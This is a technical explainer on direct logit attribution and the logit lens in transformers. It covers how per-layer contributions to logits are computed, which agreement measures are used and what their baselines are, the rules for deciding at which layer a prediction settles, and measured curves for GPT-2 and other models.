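# Direct Logit Attribution Across Layers: Locating Where a Transformer's Prediction Settles

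## How a transformer's output is built up layer by layer

Direct logit attribution (DLA) divides a language model's prediction among the parts of the network that produced it. It applies to transformers, the kind of neural network that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 and that most large language models use. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to a running total. The last step is almost a plain weighted sum of that total, so researchers can calculate how much each layer added to the score of the highest-scoring word. They plot these amounts against depth and use the curve to judge after which layer the prediction is essentially settled.

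### From text to scores

A language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are whole words, fragments of words, or punctuation marks, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers used for much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its largest version has 48 layers.

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of" to study how models recall facts. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). Each position in the text then has its own running vector of the same length, called the residual stream. Every layer computes an update, another vector of that length, and adds it to the residual stream.

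Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, transforms a copy of the residual stream at each of those positions, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at the current position. The embedding of "of" is the same in every sentence, so information about the Colosseum can reach that word's position in the prompt only through attention. The MLP works on one position at a time, so it can transform information that is already there but can't bring in any from other positions. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream.

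After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the last position to predict the next token. The final norm rescales this vector. RMSNorm divides it by the root mean square of its entries (the square root of their average square) and multiplies each entry by a learned constant; the older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first. The model then multiplies the normalized vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token. The product with each column is that token's logit. Finally, softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to one. If the model predicts correctly, "Italy" has the highest probability.

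Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that logits therefore have no absolute scale. For this reason, many analyses track a logit difference, which is the logit of one token minus that of a rival, such as "Italy" against "Spain", or "has" against "have" after "A report about the Impressionists".

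### Splitting a logit among the layers

No layer overwrites the residual stream. Each can only add to it, so at the end of the largest GPT-2 the following holds at every position:

final residual stream = embedding + update 1 + update 2 + … + update 48

A layer can still cancel something an earlier layer wrote by adding its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reported hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this, perhaps to free up room in the residual stream. The equation still holds in this case because the cancellation is one more term in the sum.

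Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term by the matrix and adding the results. As an example, an invented model has two layers and a residual stream of two numbers. Its unembedding column for "Italy" is (1, 2) and its column for "Spain" is (1, −1). The example leaves out the final norm for now.

| Term | Vector | Part of the "Italy" logit | Part of the "Spain" logit | Difference |
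|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Update of layer 1 | (0, 2) | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| Update of layer 2 | (3, −1) | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Final residual stream | (4, 1) | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The entries in each column sum to its total. Layer 2 raises the logit of "Italy" by 1 but raises that of "Spain" by 4, so it favors "Spain" over "Italy". Someone who looked only at the winning token's logit would wrongly conclude that layer 2 supports "Italy".

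The final norm complicates this because it divides by a number that depends on the whole vector, not on any one term. The usual remedy is to run the model, record that number, and divide every term by it. In the invented model it is about 2.9 (with RMSNorm), so all the entries in the last three columns shrink by the same factor and still add up. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) includes this divisor when it splits a logit difference, and gives the split as an exact identity. In practice, the terms add up to nearly the true value. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), they came to 0.04 more than the true logit margin of 4.31, and the last layer accounted for 0.7.

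Direct logit attribution (DLA) measures how much of the final logits comes from a component's output passing straight to the unembedding, with the final norm's scale held fixed. A component can be a layer, a single head or even one neuron. The contributions add up to the final logits, but as *IG-Lens* (2026) notes, they don't break down the probability, because softmax is nonlinear. For example, a layer that adds 2 to a token's logit could raise its probability from 1% to about 7%, or from 99% to about 99.9%, depending on where it started.

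Chughtai and colleagues applied the method to the Colosseum prompt and others like it, mostly in Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. They found that many components each contributed part of the answer. Some heads drew on the word "Colosseum" and raised the logits of tokens associated with it, including "Italy" and "Rome". Others drew on "country" and raised many countries, without raising the correct one more than the rest. A third group did both, and the MLPs raised countries in general. Most of these mechanisms could not have produced the answer alone, but together they raised "Italy" the most because their effects overlapped there. If that is typical, there may be no single layer at which a prediction is made, and any "settling layer" is a cutoff imposed on a gradual process.

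### Direct and indirect effects

An update can influence the logits by two routes, which Wendler (2024) describes for an attention head in *Direct logit attribution*. The head's output goes straight through the residual stream to the unembedding (the direct effect), and it also feeds into all the later layers, whose updates depend on it (the indirect effect). DLA measures only the direct effect.

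A component can have a direct logit attribution (DLA) near zero even when the prediction depends on it. Suppose a head in layer 10 copies the information "this is about the Colosseum" to the position of the token "of". The vector it writes may be nearly orthogonal to the unembedding column for "Italy", in which case the head's DLA is near zero. An MLP in layer 20 then converts that vector into one that does point towards "Italy". DLA attributes the whole contribution to the MLP, even though the MLP needed the head's output to produce it.

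*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* gives an example of this division of labour in a task where the model must label a new item after seeing labelled examples in the prompt. Some heads first collect the label values at the answer position. "Copier" heads in the last six layers then turn these values into logits, and in the Qwen model studied, fourteen heads carry half of the direct effect. The paper states that direct attribution credits the last component to write, although the information comes from earlier components. A curve of direct contributions therefore shows where the answer takes a form the unembedding can use, which may be after most of the work of finding it is done.

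### Where the ideas came from

The practice of decoding a transformer at an intermediate layer goes back to the blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), which introduced the logit lens. The lens applies the final norm and the unembedding to the residual stream after that layer, as if the model stopped there. In terms of the sum above, it keeps the embedding and the updates so far and leaves out the later ones. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) sets out the equations this way.

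When nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to GPT-2, very early layers often gave nonsense, later layers gave words of the right general kind and then good guesses, and the distribution was often close to the final one well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" at first and only later "oregressive", the correct continuation. Some predictions came late. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

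The lens works because of how trained models happen to represent information, which the architecture does not guarantee. Nostalgebraist observed that a network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at each layer, and the lens would then show gibberish even though all the information was there. Researchers have since built fitted readouts, which estimate a correction for each layer from data. Nostalgebraist also warned that the residual stream probably holds information that a list of next-token scores cannot show.

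A year later, Elhage and colleagues used the same additive structure to study very small transformers, with one or two layers and no MLPs, but drew a different conclusion. They thought it was better to multiply out the weights and see how each component connects to the logits than to look at the residual stream, which is only the sum of what many components wrote. One term in their expansion runs directly from the embedding to the unembedding, bypassing every layer. It depends only on the current token, so it can supply at most statistics about pairs of tokens, such as "Obama" being likely after "Barack", and the layers must supply everything else the prediction uses.

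The lens and DLA therefore use the same sum for different purposes. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the lens identifies where an answer becomes visible, while DLA identifies the component that writes it.

### What "finished" can mean

When someone reports that a prediction is finished by layer 30, the claim could be any of four:

1. The top token no longer changes. Whatever leads after layer 30 still leads at the end.
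2. The whole distribution is close to the final one, including the probabilities of the runners-up.
3. The remaining layers could be dropped without changing the model's output.
4. No further information from other tokens comes in. Later layers may go on processing, but only what has already arrived at this position.

A model's top token can settle many layers before its probabilities do. Suppose the logit lens gives these readouts for a 48-layer model on the Colosseum prompt: after layer 20, "Italy" 30%, "France" 28%, "Spain" 25% and everything else 17%; after layer 48, "Italy" 97% and 1% each for "France", "Spain" and everything else. "Italy" leads at layer 20 and at every layer after it, so by the top-token standard the prediction settles at layer 20. But the logit difference between "Italy" and "France" (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) is 0.07 at layer 20 and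 about 4.6 at layer 48, so nearly all of it comes from layers that don't change the top token. If the model stopped at layer 20, always picking the likeliest token would still produce "Italy", but sampling according to the probabilities would produce something else 70% of the time.

Even if the lens distribution after layer 36 of a 48-layer model exactly matches the final one, skipping the remaining layers may affect later tokens. Stopping at layer 36 would leave the next token unchanged. But when the model processes a new position, the attention heads in layer 40 use the residual stream at earlier positions as it stood on entering layer 40, and that state does not exist for a token that stopped at layer 36. Confirming the match also requires running all 48 layers.

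*MicroLens* (2026) describes a "handoff", in which attention moves attributes of the subject to the last token at specific layers, and credits the finding to earlier work by Geva and colleagues. After the handoff, the MLPs may need several more layers to turn "Colosseum, Roman, ancient" into "Italy". Until then, the lens can rank another word first, even though the last token already has the information needed to predict "Italy".

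Which of these meanings researchers use determines which layers they examine. If they want to know how the model arrived at "Italy" but stop at layer 20 because the top-ranked token doesn't change after that, they miss almost everything that made the model confident. Intermediate readouts can also contain information that the final answer leaves out. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites studies in which these readouts contained facts the model had been instructed not to reveal. A search for such facts has to include layers where they are readable and the final answer has not yet displaced them.

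Engineers care where a prediction settles because stopping there could save computation. A transformer's layers are usually all the same size, so if the model could stop after layer 36 of 48 for a given token, it would do about a quarter less layer computation for that token. The savings would add up over the hundreds or thousands of tokens in an answer. But stopping early works only if the remaining layers are unnecessary, and a top token that has stopped changing doesn't show that they are.

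## How the curves are computed and what the arithmetic guarantees

To compute each curve of agreement over depth, the researcher runs the model normally and records the vector each layer adds to the residual stream. The rest is arithmetic that can be done by hand on a small example. Some features of the curves follow from that arithmetic alone and would appear even if the recorded vectors were random, so they are not evidence about how a trained model works.

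### From updates to logit contributions

For one position in a text, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model and record the embedding, each layer's update, and the number by which the final norm divides the residual stream (its scale).
2. Divide the embedding and every update by that scale, then multiply each entry by the constant the final norm has learned for it (the gain).
3. Multiply each of these vectors by the unembedding. The embedding and each layer now have a list of contributions, one number per vocabulary token.
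4. Subtract from each list its own mean.
5. Add up the lists and check the total against the model's final logits, minus their mean.

Before the mean comes off, the contribution of layer l to the logit of token t is

(gain × update l ÷ scale) · (unembedding column of t)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. For the largest GPT-2 the procedure gives 49 lists of 50,257 numbers at every position.

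Step 2 uses the scale from the actual run for every term. *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, a documentation page for TransformerLens, a software library many researchers use for this work, explains that the scale belongs to the residual stream as a whole, so it makes no sense to normalize each piece separately. Doing so would make an update a tenth as long as another come out the same length, and the pieces would no longer add up to the logits. The drawback of using a shared scale is that a component that acts mainly by changing the scale gets no credit for doing so.

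Conventions differ between papers. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) includes both the gain and the recorded scale, as above. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) leaves layer normalization out of its formulas. Leaving out the scale is harmless within one position, because it divides every term by the same number and so can't alter any comparison between layers. It does matter when someone averages contributions over many prompts, since prompts with a long final residual stream then count for more. Leaving out the gain is worse. It multiplies different entries by different constants, so without it the vectors point in different directions and the unembedding gives different logits. (Some software avoids the issue by multiplying the gain into the unembedding beforehand.)

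The sum in step 5 is mainly a test of the code. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for models that output a single score instead of a list of logits, requires the contributions plus the output bias to match the model's own score to floating-point precision. Language models usually run at lower numerical precision, so the match is looser. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the contributions of all heads and MLPs summed to within 0.05 of the answer's logit. A larger gap suggests a missing term or a wrong scale. But a perfect match is not evidence that the split is a good explanation, because any set of vectors with the right total would pass.

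The same arithmetic can also split a head's contribution by source position, because the head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* does this, then separately totals the contributions from the system's instructions and from the user's.

Step 4 removes the arbitrary constant in the logits. The contributions still add up afterwards because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Some measures of agreement depend heavily on this step.

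### Three curves from one run

Researchers draw at least three different curves from these records.

The *layer curve* compares each layer's own contributions with the final logits. It shows which layers push toward the final prediction.

The *cumulative curve* compares cumulative DLA (the sum of the contributions of the embedding and all layers so far) with the final logits. It always ends in perfect agreement because cumulative DLA equals the final logits after the last layer. People usually have this curve in mind when they speak of a prediction settling.

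The *stream curve* compares each update with the residual stream before the update is added, either by direction or by length. It doesn't use the unembedding or the final logits. A layer could write a long vector in a new direction that the unembedding barely picks up, and the curve would show a large change even though the prediction hardly changed. A short update can also change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher while barely showing on the curve. The curve shows how much a layer changes the stream, but using it to locate where a prediction settles requires a separate argument that links changes in the stream to changes in the prediction.

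### Measures of agreement

Five measures are common, and they can disagree about the same model on the same prompt.

*Cosine similarity* is the dot product of two lists of numbers divided by the product of their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is 1 if the lists point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on either list's length.

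The *rank correlation* used here is Spearman's, which replaces each score with its rank and then correlates the ranks. It is 1 if two readouts order the tokens identically and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

*Top-k overlap* is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that two readouts have in common. Top-1 overlap is 1 if they have the same highest-scoring token and 0 otherwise.

*KL divergence* compares the token probabilities at a layer with the final ones. It is the sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q), where p is a token's final probability and q is its probability at that layer. It is large when the layer gives little probability to a token that the final output favors.

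A layer's *projection share* is the dot product of its contributions with the final logits, divided by the squared length of the final logits. The contributions of all layers add up to the final logits, so the shares add up to 1. A share can be negative, and it can exceed 1 if other layers have negative shares.

An invented model with four layers and four tokens shows how these come apart. The embedding contributes nothing. The cumulative logits already have mean zero:

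| After layer | Logits of A, B, C, D | Cosine | That layer's share | Rank correlation | Probability of A | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, −1, −2 | 0.894 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 3, 5, −3, −5 | 0.926 | 0.34 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 6, 7, −6, −7 | 0.976 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 8, 6, −8, −6 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.88 | 0 |

We can check the entry for layer 1 using its dot product with the final logits, 1×8 + 2×6 + 1×8 + 2×6 = 40, and the lengths of the two vectors, √10 and √200. The cosine is 40/44.7 = 0.894, and the projection share is 40/200 = 0.20.

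After layer 3, B still leads with probability 0.73, although the cosine is already close to its final value. Layer 4 then puts A ahead with probability 0.88. Rank correlation stays at 0.6 through the first three layers because A and B are in the wrong order, and so are C and D. Top-1 overlap is 0 until the last layer, while top-2 overlap is 1 from the start. Between layers 1 and 2, KL divergence gets worse even though the cosine improves, because layer 2 makes the model more confident in the wrong token.

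Layer 4's contribution can be correctly described by three different figures, depending on what is measured. Its projection share, which describes the whole list of logits, is 10%. The logit difference between A and B rose from −1 before the layer to +2 after it, so layer 4 contributed 3, or 150% of the net difference of 2. It also raised the probability of A by 0.61. According to TransformerLens, choosing which tokens to compare is "both important and difficult", and its guidance is to also look at a component's effect on the whole vocabulary.

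The layer curve differs again, with cosines of 0.894, 0.943, 0.998 and 0.447 for layers 1 to 4. Layer 3 is almost perfectly aligned with the final logits, although B is still ahead after it. For the stream curve, if the unembedding only multiplies the residual stream by a constant, directions are the same in the stream and the logits. The updates of layers 2, 3 and 4 then have cosines of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.24 with the stream they join. Layer 4 stands out as a change of direction, but seeing that this change made A win requires the unembedding.

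Cosine is so high in the example partly because C and D stay far below A and B throughout, and getting them roughly right counts as much as getting A and B right. The problem is much worse with real vocabularies. If 50,000 tokens have centered logits with a typical size of 2, and the two leading tokens swap logits of 15 and 13, the cosine between the lists before and after the swap is about 0.99998, even though a different token now ranks first. Rank correlation has the same weakness, since it weighs the order of the 30,000th and 40,000th tokens as heavily as the order at the top. Neither measure can support a claim about which token the model will produce, so top-1 overlap or a logit difference is better for that purpose.

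Without centering, cosine is nearly useless. In the example, adding 20 to every logit at layer 1 and at the end changes no probabilities, but it raises the cosine for layer 1 from 0.894 to 0.963. A larger constant would bring the cosine arbitrarily close to 1.

*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), which studies protein sequence models, plots KL divergence and top-1 overlap side by side against depth. Together they cover the top prediction and the rest of the distribution. A layer with full top-1 overlap but a large KL divergence has the same top predictions as the final output, with different confidence. If the KL divergence is small but top-1 overlap is poor, the top candidates in the final output were probably nearly tied.

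### Cumulative DLA and the logit lens

Cumulative DLA and the logit lens both take the residual stream after some layer and pass it through the final norm's gain and the unembedding. The only difference is the scale. Cumulative DLA divides by the scale of the final residual stream, and the logit lens by the scale of the stream at that layer. If the final norm is RMSNorm and the model adds no bias to its output, it follows that

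lens logits at layer l = cumulative DLA at layer l × (final scale ÷ scale at layer l)

The factor in brackets is a positive number that is the same for all tokens. Multiplying a vector of logits by a positive number changes neither its direction nor the order of its entries, so the two methods give the same cosine with the final logits, rank correlation and top-k overlap. Agreement between the two curves on any of these measures is therefore guaranteed and provides no additional evidence.

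Probabilities do depend on the factor. In the worked example, again with an unembedding that only multiplies by a constant, the factor is √200/√10 = 4.47 after layer 1, then 1.71, 1.08 and finally 1:

| After layer | Probability of A, cumulative DLA | Probability of A, logit lens | KL divergence, cumulative DLA | KL divergence, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 3.59 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 1.52 | 2.69 |
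| 3 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction improves steadily under the logit lens, but under cumulative DLA it gets worse before it gets better. The logit lens rescales the short early residual stream to full length, which turns a slight preference into a confident prediction, here a 99% probability for B after layer 1. Cumulative DLA keeps early layers' contributions at the size they have in the final sum, so it gives a flatter distribution. Neither distribution is the model's true state after layer 1, since the model never computes a next-token distribution there. KL curves from the two methods should not be compared with each other.

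Software can blur the distinction between the logit lens and cumulative DLA. TransformerLens describes its function for the accumulated residual stream as the way to do a logit lens analysis. But its helper for normalizing that stack applies one layer's cached scale to every entry, by default the final scale, so the result is strictly cumulative DLA. This doesn't affect the documentation's example, which uses only ranks. The example tracks the rank of " road" after "Why did the chicken cross the" in a tiny eight-layer model. The zero-based rank goes from 4,442 at the embedding to 78 on entering the second-to-last layer, back to 387, and then to 6 at the output. Converting the same logits to probabilities and calling them logit-lens probabilities would be wrong, because the logits are off by the ratio of the scales.

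The equality also requires that LayerNorm add no bias. Subtracting the mean is linear and doesn't affect the equality, but LayerNorm usually also adds a learned constant vector at the end. If both methods include this bias, it has relatively more weight in cumulative DLA at early layers, where the residual stream's contribution is divided by the larger final scale. The rankings can then differ. Leaving the bias out of both methods restores the equality, but then even the last layer's readout no longer matches the model's output exactly.

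### How far a curve rises without any settling

Suppose each layer's contribution is orthogonal to all the others. This is a reasonable starting assumption because two random vectors in 1,600 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.025.

Write S for the sum of the contributions up to layer l, and F for the final logits. The dot product of S with F includes each early contribution's product with itself, plus its products with all the others, which are zero. So it equals the squared length of S, and

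cosine of S and F = (length of S)² ÷ (length of S × length of F) = length of S ÷ length of F

If all L contributions are equally long and mutually orthogonal, the length of S grows as the square root of the number of layers, and the cosine at layer l is √(l/L). That is 0.5 a quarter of the way through, 0.71 at half depth and 0.87 at three quarters. Although the layers are unrelated and contribute equally, the curve rises steeply at first and then more gently, which looks like a prediction that forms early and gets refined. The cumulative projection share is l/L, a straight line, so it doesn't give this impression.

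A rising cosine curve is therefore evidence of settling only to the extent that it departs from the baseline, which depends on the lengths of the contribution vectors.

In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth. In the largest GPT-2, it grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. One proposed explanation is that each layer receives only a normalized copy of the stream, so it is hard to erase old information accurately and easier to outweigh it by writing something larger. In some other open models, however, the norm shrinks in the later layers.

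If the contributions to the logits grow in the same way and remain at right angles, the cosine after layer l is 1.045^(−(L − l)). For 48 layers, it is 0.35 at half depth instead of 0.71, and it reaches 0.95 at layer 47 instead of 44. The late rise would look like a decision made at the end, even though the layers' contributions are again unrelated. Growth also affects the logit lens, since 24 layers of 4.5% growth multiply the length by 2.9. A lead of 1 in cumulative DLA at half depth becomes a lead of 2.9 under the lens, which, with only two tokens, raises the leading token's probability from 73% to 95%.

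Contributions that agree slightly have a large effect the other way. Let all 48 contributions be equally long again, but give every pair of them a cosine of 0.1. The cosine of the cumulative sum with the final logits is now

√(l/L) × √((1 + 0.1(L − 1)) ÷ (1 + 0.1(l − 1)))

This is 0.93 at half depth and passes 0.95 at layer 29. Such slight agreement may have nothing to do with the prompt. If every layer slightly raises common words and lowers rare ones, regardless of the text, the contributions share a direction and the curve rises steeply in the early layers. Centering doesn't remove this effect, because it subtracts the same constant from every token, while the preference for common words affects tokens differently.

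Two controls would help. The first keeps the measured length of every contribution but randomizes its direction, which gives the baseline for that model and prompt. The second compares the cumulative sum with the final logits of an unrelated prompt. If this curve rises nearly as fast as the original, most of the agreement reflects general features of language rather than this prediction.

### Models that cap their logits

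Some models apply one more function to their logits before softmax. According to *Sparse Readout Prism*, the Gemma-4 models replace each logit x with 30 × tanh(x/30). This softcap barely changes small logits and keeps large ones below 30. It preserves the order of the tokens, so rank correlation and top-k overlap don't change, but it does change probabilities and therefore KL divergence. For example, logits of 30 and 24 become 22.8 and 19.9. The gap shrinks from 6 to 2.9, and the probability of the higher-scoring token, counting only these two, falls from 99.8% to 95%.

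The cap applies to the total logit rather than to each layer's contribution, so the capped logit cannot be split linearly across layers. *Sparse Readout Prism* excluded its two Gemma models from the tests that need linear scores. One can still apply DLA to the logits before the cap, as long as the claim is about those logits.

Centering also needs care, because adding a constant to every logit before the cap changes the probabilities. Logits of 10 and 8 come out 1.8 apart, while logits of 30 and 28 come out 0.9 apart. Anyone computing probabilities for such a model has to apply the cap to the uncentered logits and subtract a mean only afterward, if at all.

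### Levels and increments

The logit lens gives a level at each layer, such as a 40% probability for Paris, while DLA gives increments, such as the 2 that a layer adds to the logit of Paris. *IG-Lens* is designed to give increments of probability. It uses integrated gradients, a method that moves along a path between two inputs and adds up how sensitive the output is at each step. The path runs in straight lines through the residual streams of the chosen layers, starting from an average of the vectors over the positions of the text. The output is the logit lens's probability for one token.

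By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of a gradient along a path is the output at the end minus the output at the start. So each layer's share is the logit-lens probability at that layer minus the probability at the previous chosen layer. When the shares are summed, the intermediate probabilities cancel and only the total change remains. The paper gives a proof of this, and its default method computes no gradients.

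The sum is exact, as it would be for any sequence of numbers, and anyone with the lens probabilities can get the increments by subtraction. The paper describes the cancelling sum as elementary. Its contribution is a convenient display, especially of layers that lower the probability of the eventual answer.

It also recommends DLA-style decomposition for measuring a layer's total causal effect. That advice is wrong because DLA, like *IG-Lens*, leaves out indirect effects.

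In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 16-layer model, answers "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The method was applied to layers 12 to 16. For the token "capital", layer 12 contributes 0.959 of the probability, layers 13 to 15 contribute 0.033, −0.081 and 0.080, and layer 16 contributes almost nothing. For "anoi", the second half of the city's name, layer 16 contributes 0.59. The paper defines the onset of a prediction as the earliest layer by which a fixed fraction of the probability has accumulated, and gives it as layer 12 for "capital" and layer 16 for "anoi".

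Layer 12 is the first layer in the chosen set, so its share includes the contributions of all earlier layers. An onset of 12 therefore means "at or before layer 12", and a finer set might have placed it at any earlier layer. *IG-Lens* acknowledges that the shares depend on the chosen layers.

The onset also depends on the chosen fraction. For "Vietnam", the cumulative probabilities after layers 12 to 16 are 0.50, 0.55, 0.69, 0.88 and 1, so the onset is layer 12 with a fraction of one half and layer 16 with a fraction of nine tenths.

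*IG-Lens* states that onset "has no intrinsic ground truth", and this is true of settling layers generally. Nothing inside the network can confirm that a token settled at layer 13 and not at layer 15, so a definition can be judged only by whether it predicts something else. The paper proposes two such tests but reports no results from either. The first is whether onset comes later for tokens that are harder to predict. The second, which the paper treats as the main test, is whether removing or altering the onset layer lowers the token's probability more than doing the same to a layer with a small share.

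### Turning a curve into a layer

Finding the settling layer from a curve requires a threshold and a rule for curves that cross it more than once. A first-crossing rule takes the earliest layer at which agreement passes the threshold. A stays rule takes the earliest layer from which agreement remains past the threshold until the end. The two rules give the same layer when a curve only ever improves, but real curves often reverse.

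For one prompt, *Sparse Readout Prism* lists the logit lens's top token at every layer of Ministral-3-8B. After "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", "Paris" leads at layers 25 to 31, a run of underscores leads at layer 32, and "Paris" leads again at layers 33 and 34. First crossing gives layer 25, and the stays rule gives layer 33. Two words earlier, after "in the", the model's final top token is "city". It first leads at layer 13 and then loses the lead several times to "center", "Paris" or "heart". It regains the lead for the last time at layer 34, the output, so the two rules differ by 21 layers for this token.

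In the *IG-Lens* example, the probability of "capital" passes 95% at layer 12, dips to 91% at layer 14 and recovers at layer 15. With a threshold of 95%, the settling layer is 12 by first crossing and 15 by the stays rule. The paper's current code instead adds up the absolute sizes of the increments and takes the layer at which this sum reaches a set fraction of its total, so a fall in probability counts as progress. If the probability went from 0 to 0.9, down to 0.1 and up to 1, the absolute changes would total 2.6, and the running sum would pass half of that at the second step, when the probability has just dropped to 0.1. The paper switches to a stays rule with signed increments for its planned evaluation.

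Published definitions differ. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, uses the layer from which the logit lens's top token no longer changes. An appendix to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) uses a fitted readout and records the last layer at which the token the model finally predicts crosses a given rank, such as the top 5. It averages these layers over many tokens, so individual tokens may settle later than the average.

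Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. This makes it symmetric and gives it a fixed maximum (1 in bits, 0.69 in natural units). They call a token settled once the lowest value so far is at or below 0.5, and "deep-thinking" if it first settles in roughly the last 15% of layers. This is a first-crossing rule, because the running minimum can never rise and a token that has once reached the threshold stays settled however far its distribution moves away afterwards. The running minimum therefore makes the criterion less strict, although the paper introduces it "to enforce a strict notion of settling".

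A threshold of 0.5 is also generous. In the worked example, the logit-lens readouts diverge from the final distribution by 0.68, 0.63, 0.32 and 0 bits, so the prediction counts as settled at layer 3, even though B still leads there with 75%. In nats the same values are 0.47, 0.44, 0.22 and 0, so the prediction counts as settled at layer 1. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same divergence but chooses a separate threshold for each architecture. That may be sensible because scales differ so much between models, but it means that a settling layer of 20 in one architecture and 25 in another are based on different thresholds.

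First crossing can pick a layer too early, because with dozens of layers and a loose threshold, a readout may come close to the final output by chance. The stays rule can pick one too late because of a single odd layer near the end, like layer 32 in Ministral. It also returns a layer even for a curve that is pure noise, since the last layer agrees with itself by definition. The stays rule suits the claim that later layers do nothing more to the winner, while first crossing suits the weaker claim that the answer was readable by some layer. When a study can report both, the distance between them shows how many layers passed between the answer first becoming readable and becoming stable.

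## Curves measured on trained models

GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version of GPT-2, usually completes "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". In this task, called indirect object identification, the model has to predict the name that has appeared once rather than the name that has appeared twice. It became a standard test case after Wang and colleagues traced the behavior to 26 attention heads in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The task suits DLA because the other name is an obvious rival token, and the logit difference between the two names separates the choice of name from the rest of the prediction, such as whether a name should come next at all.

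TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* measures this difference on eight prompts, made from four sentences with the names in both roles. The average is 3.55 in favor of the right name, which makes it about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. Single prompts range from 1.72 to 5.77. The learned bias in the final norm raises "John" by 1 relative to "Mary" in every prompt, but this cancels in the average because each name is the right answer equally often.

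The layer curve for this task comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (Florencio and Barton, 2025), an undergraduate project that compares ordinary GPT-2 small with a version trained on scrambled tokens. In the ordinary model, layers 1 to 6 (numbered from 0 to 11) contribute little to the logit difference. Layer 7 is the first to contribute clearly, layer 9 raises the difference the most, and layers 10 and 11 lower it. Two heads in layer 9 account for most of the increase, and one head in layer 10 and one in layer 11 account for much of the decrease.

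Cumulative DLA therefore peaks after layer 9, where its lead for the right name is larger than the finished model's, and then falls to its final value over the last two layers. This prediction has settled by layer 9 if settling means leading by at least the final margin. If settling means being within, say, 10% of the final margin, it could happen as late as layer 11, depending on how much the last two layers subtract.

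Florencio and Barton also ran a patching experiment, and its results seem to place the end of the computation at an earlier layer. They gave the model an altered prompt that leads to the wrong name, replaced the residual stream at one position and layer with the one from the original prompt, and measured how far the output moved back toward the original. The important information moved from the repeated name to the last token between layers 6 and 8. They concluded that layers 9 to 11 mostly preserve a result that has already been computed, but this conflicts with their layer curve, in which layer 9 contributes the most.

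The two results are consistent if the information that arrives by layer 8 is about which name to ignore. According to TransformerLens, the model uses heads that attend to the earlier names, and information about the repetition keeps them from attending to the repeated one. When the altered prompt changes only which name repeats, "Mary" is still available earlier in the text, so restoring the information about the repetition is enough to restore the answer, even though no layer has yet written "Mary" at the last position. DLA points to a later layer than patching does because it measures where the answer is written, not where the outcome is determined.

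### The top token and the runners-up

Most text has no obvious rival to compare with the winning token, so early studies of settling tracked the top token instead. Geva and colleagues (2021) measured how often the top token of an intermediate readout matched the final one. They later studied saturation (2022), where a prediction saturates at the layer from which its top token no longer changes. This is the stays rule applied to top-1 overlap. Lioubashevski and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to lower-ranked tokens and reported that the top tokens become fixed in order of rank, starting with first place.

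Some of that ordering would appear even if models didn't fix their top tokens one after another, because the first token often has the widest lead. In one example from the TransformerLens demo, the final logits are 18.09 for "Mary", 15.38 for "the", 15.35 for "John" and 15.25 for "them". A late layer that moved each logit up or down by as much as 0.2 could reorder the last three tokens but could not displace "Mary". To show that a model does fix its top tokens in sequence, a study would have to compare ranks separated by similar logit gaps.

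*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) applied the logit lens to two models that take speech as input. It counted a layer as correct if the layer's top three tokens included the model's final top token. For Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy reaches 40% in the middle layers, then climbs from layer 21 toward 100%. For Kimi-Audio, it is zero until layer 19 and rises sharply at layer 21.

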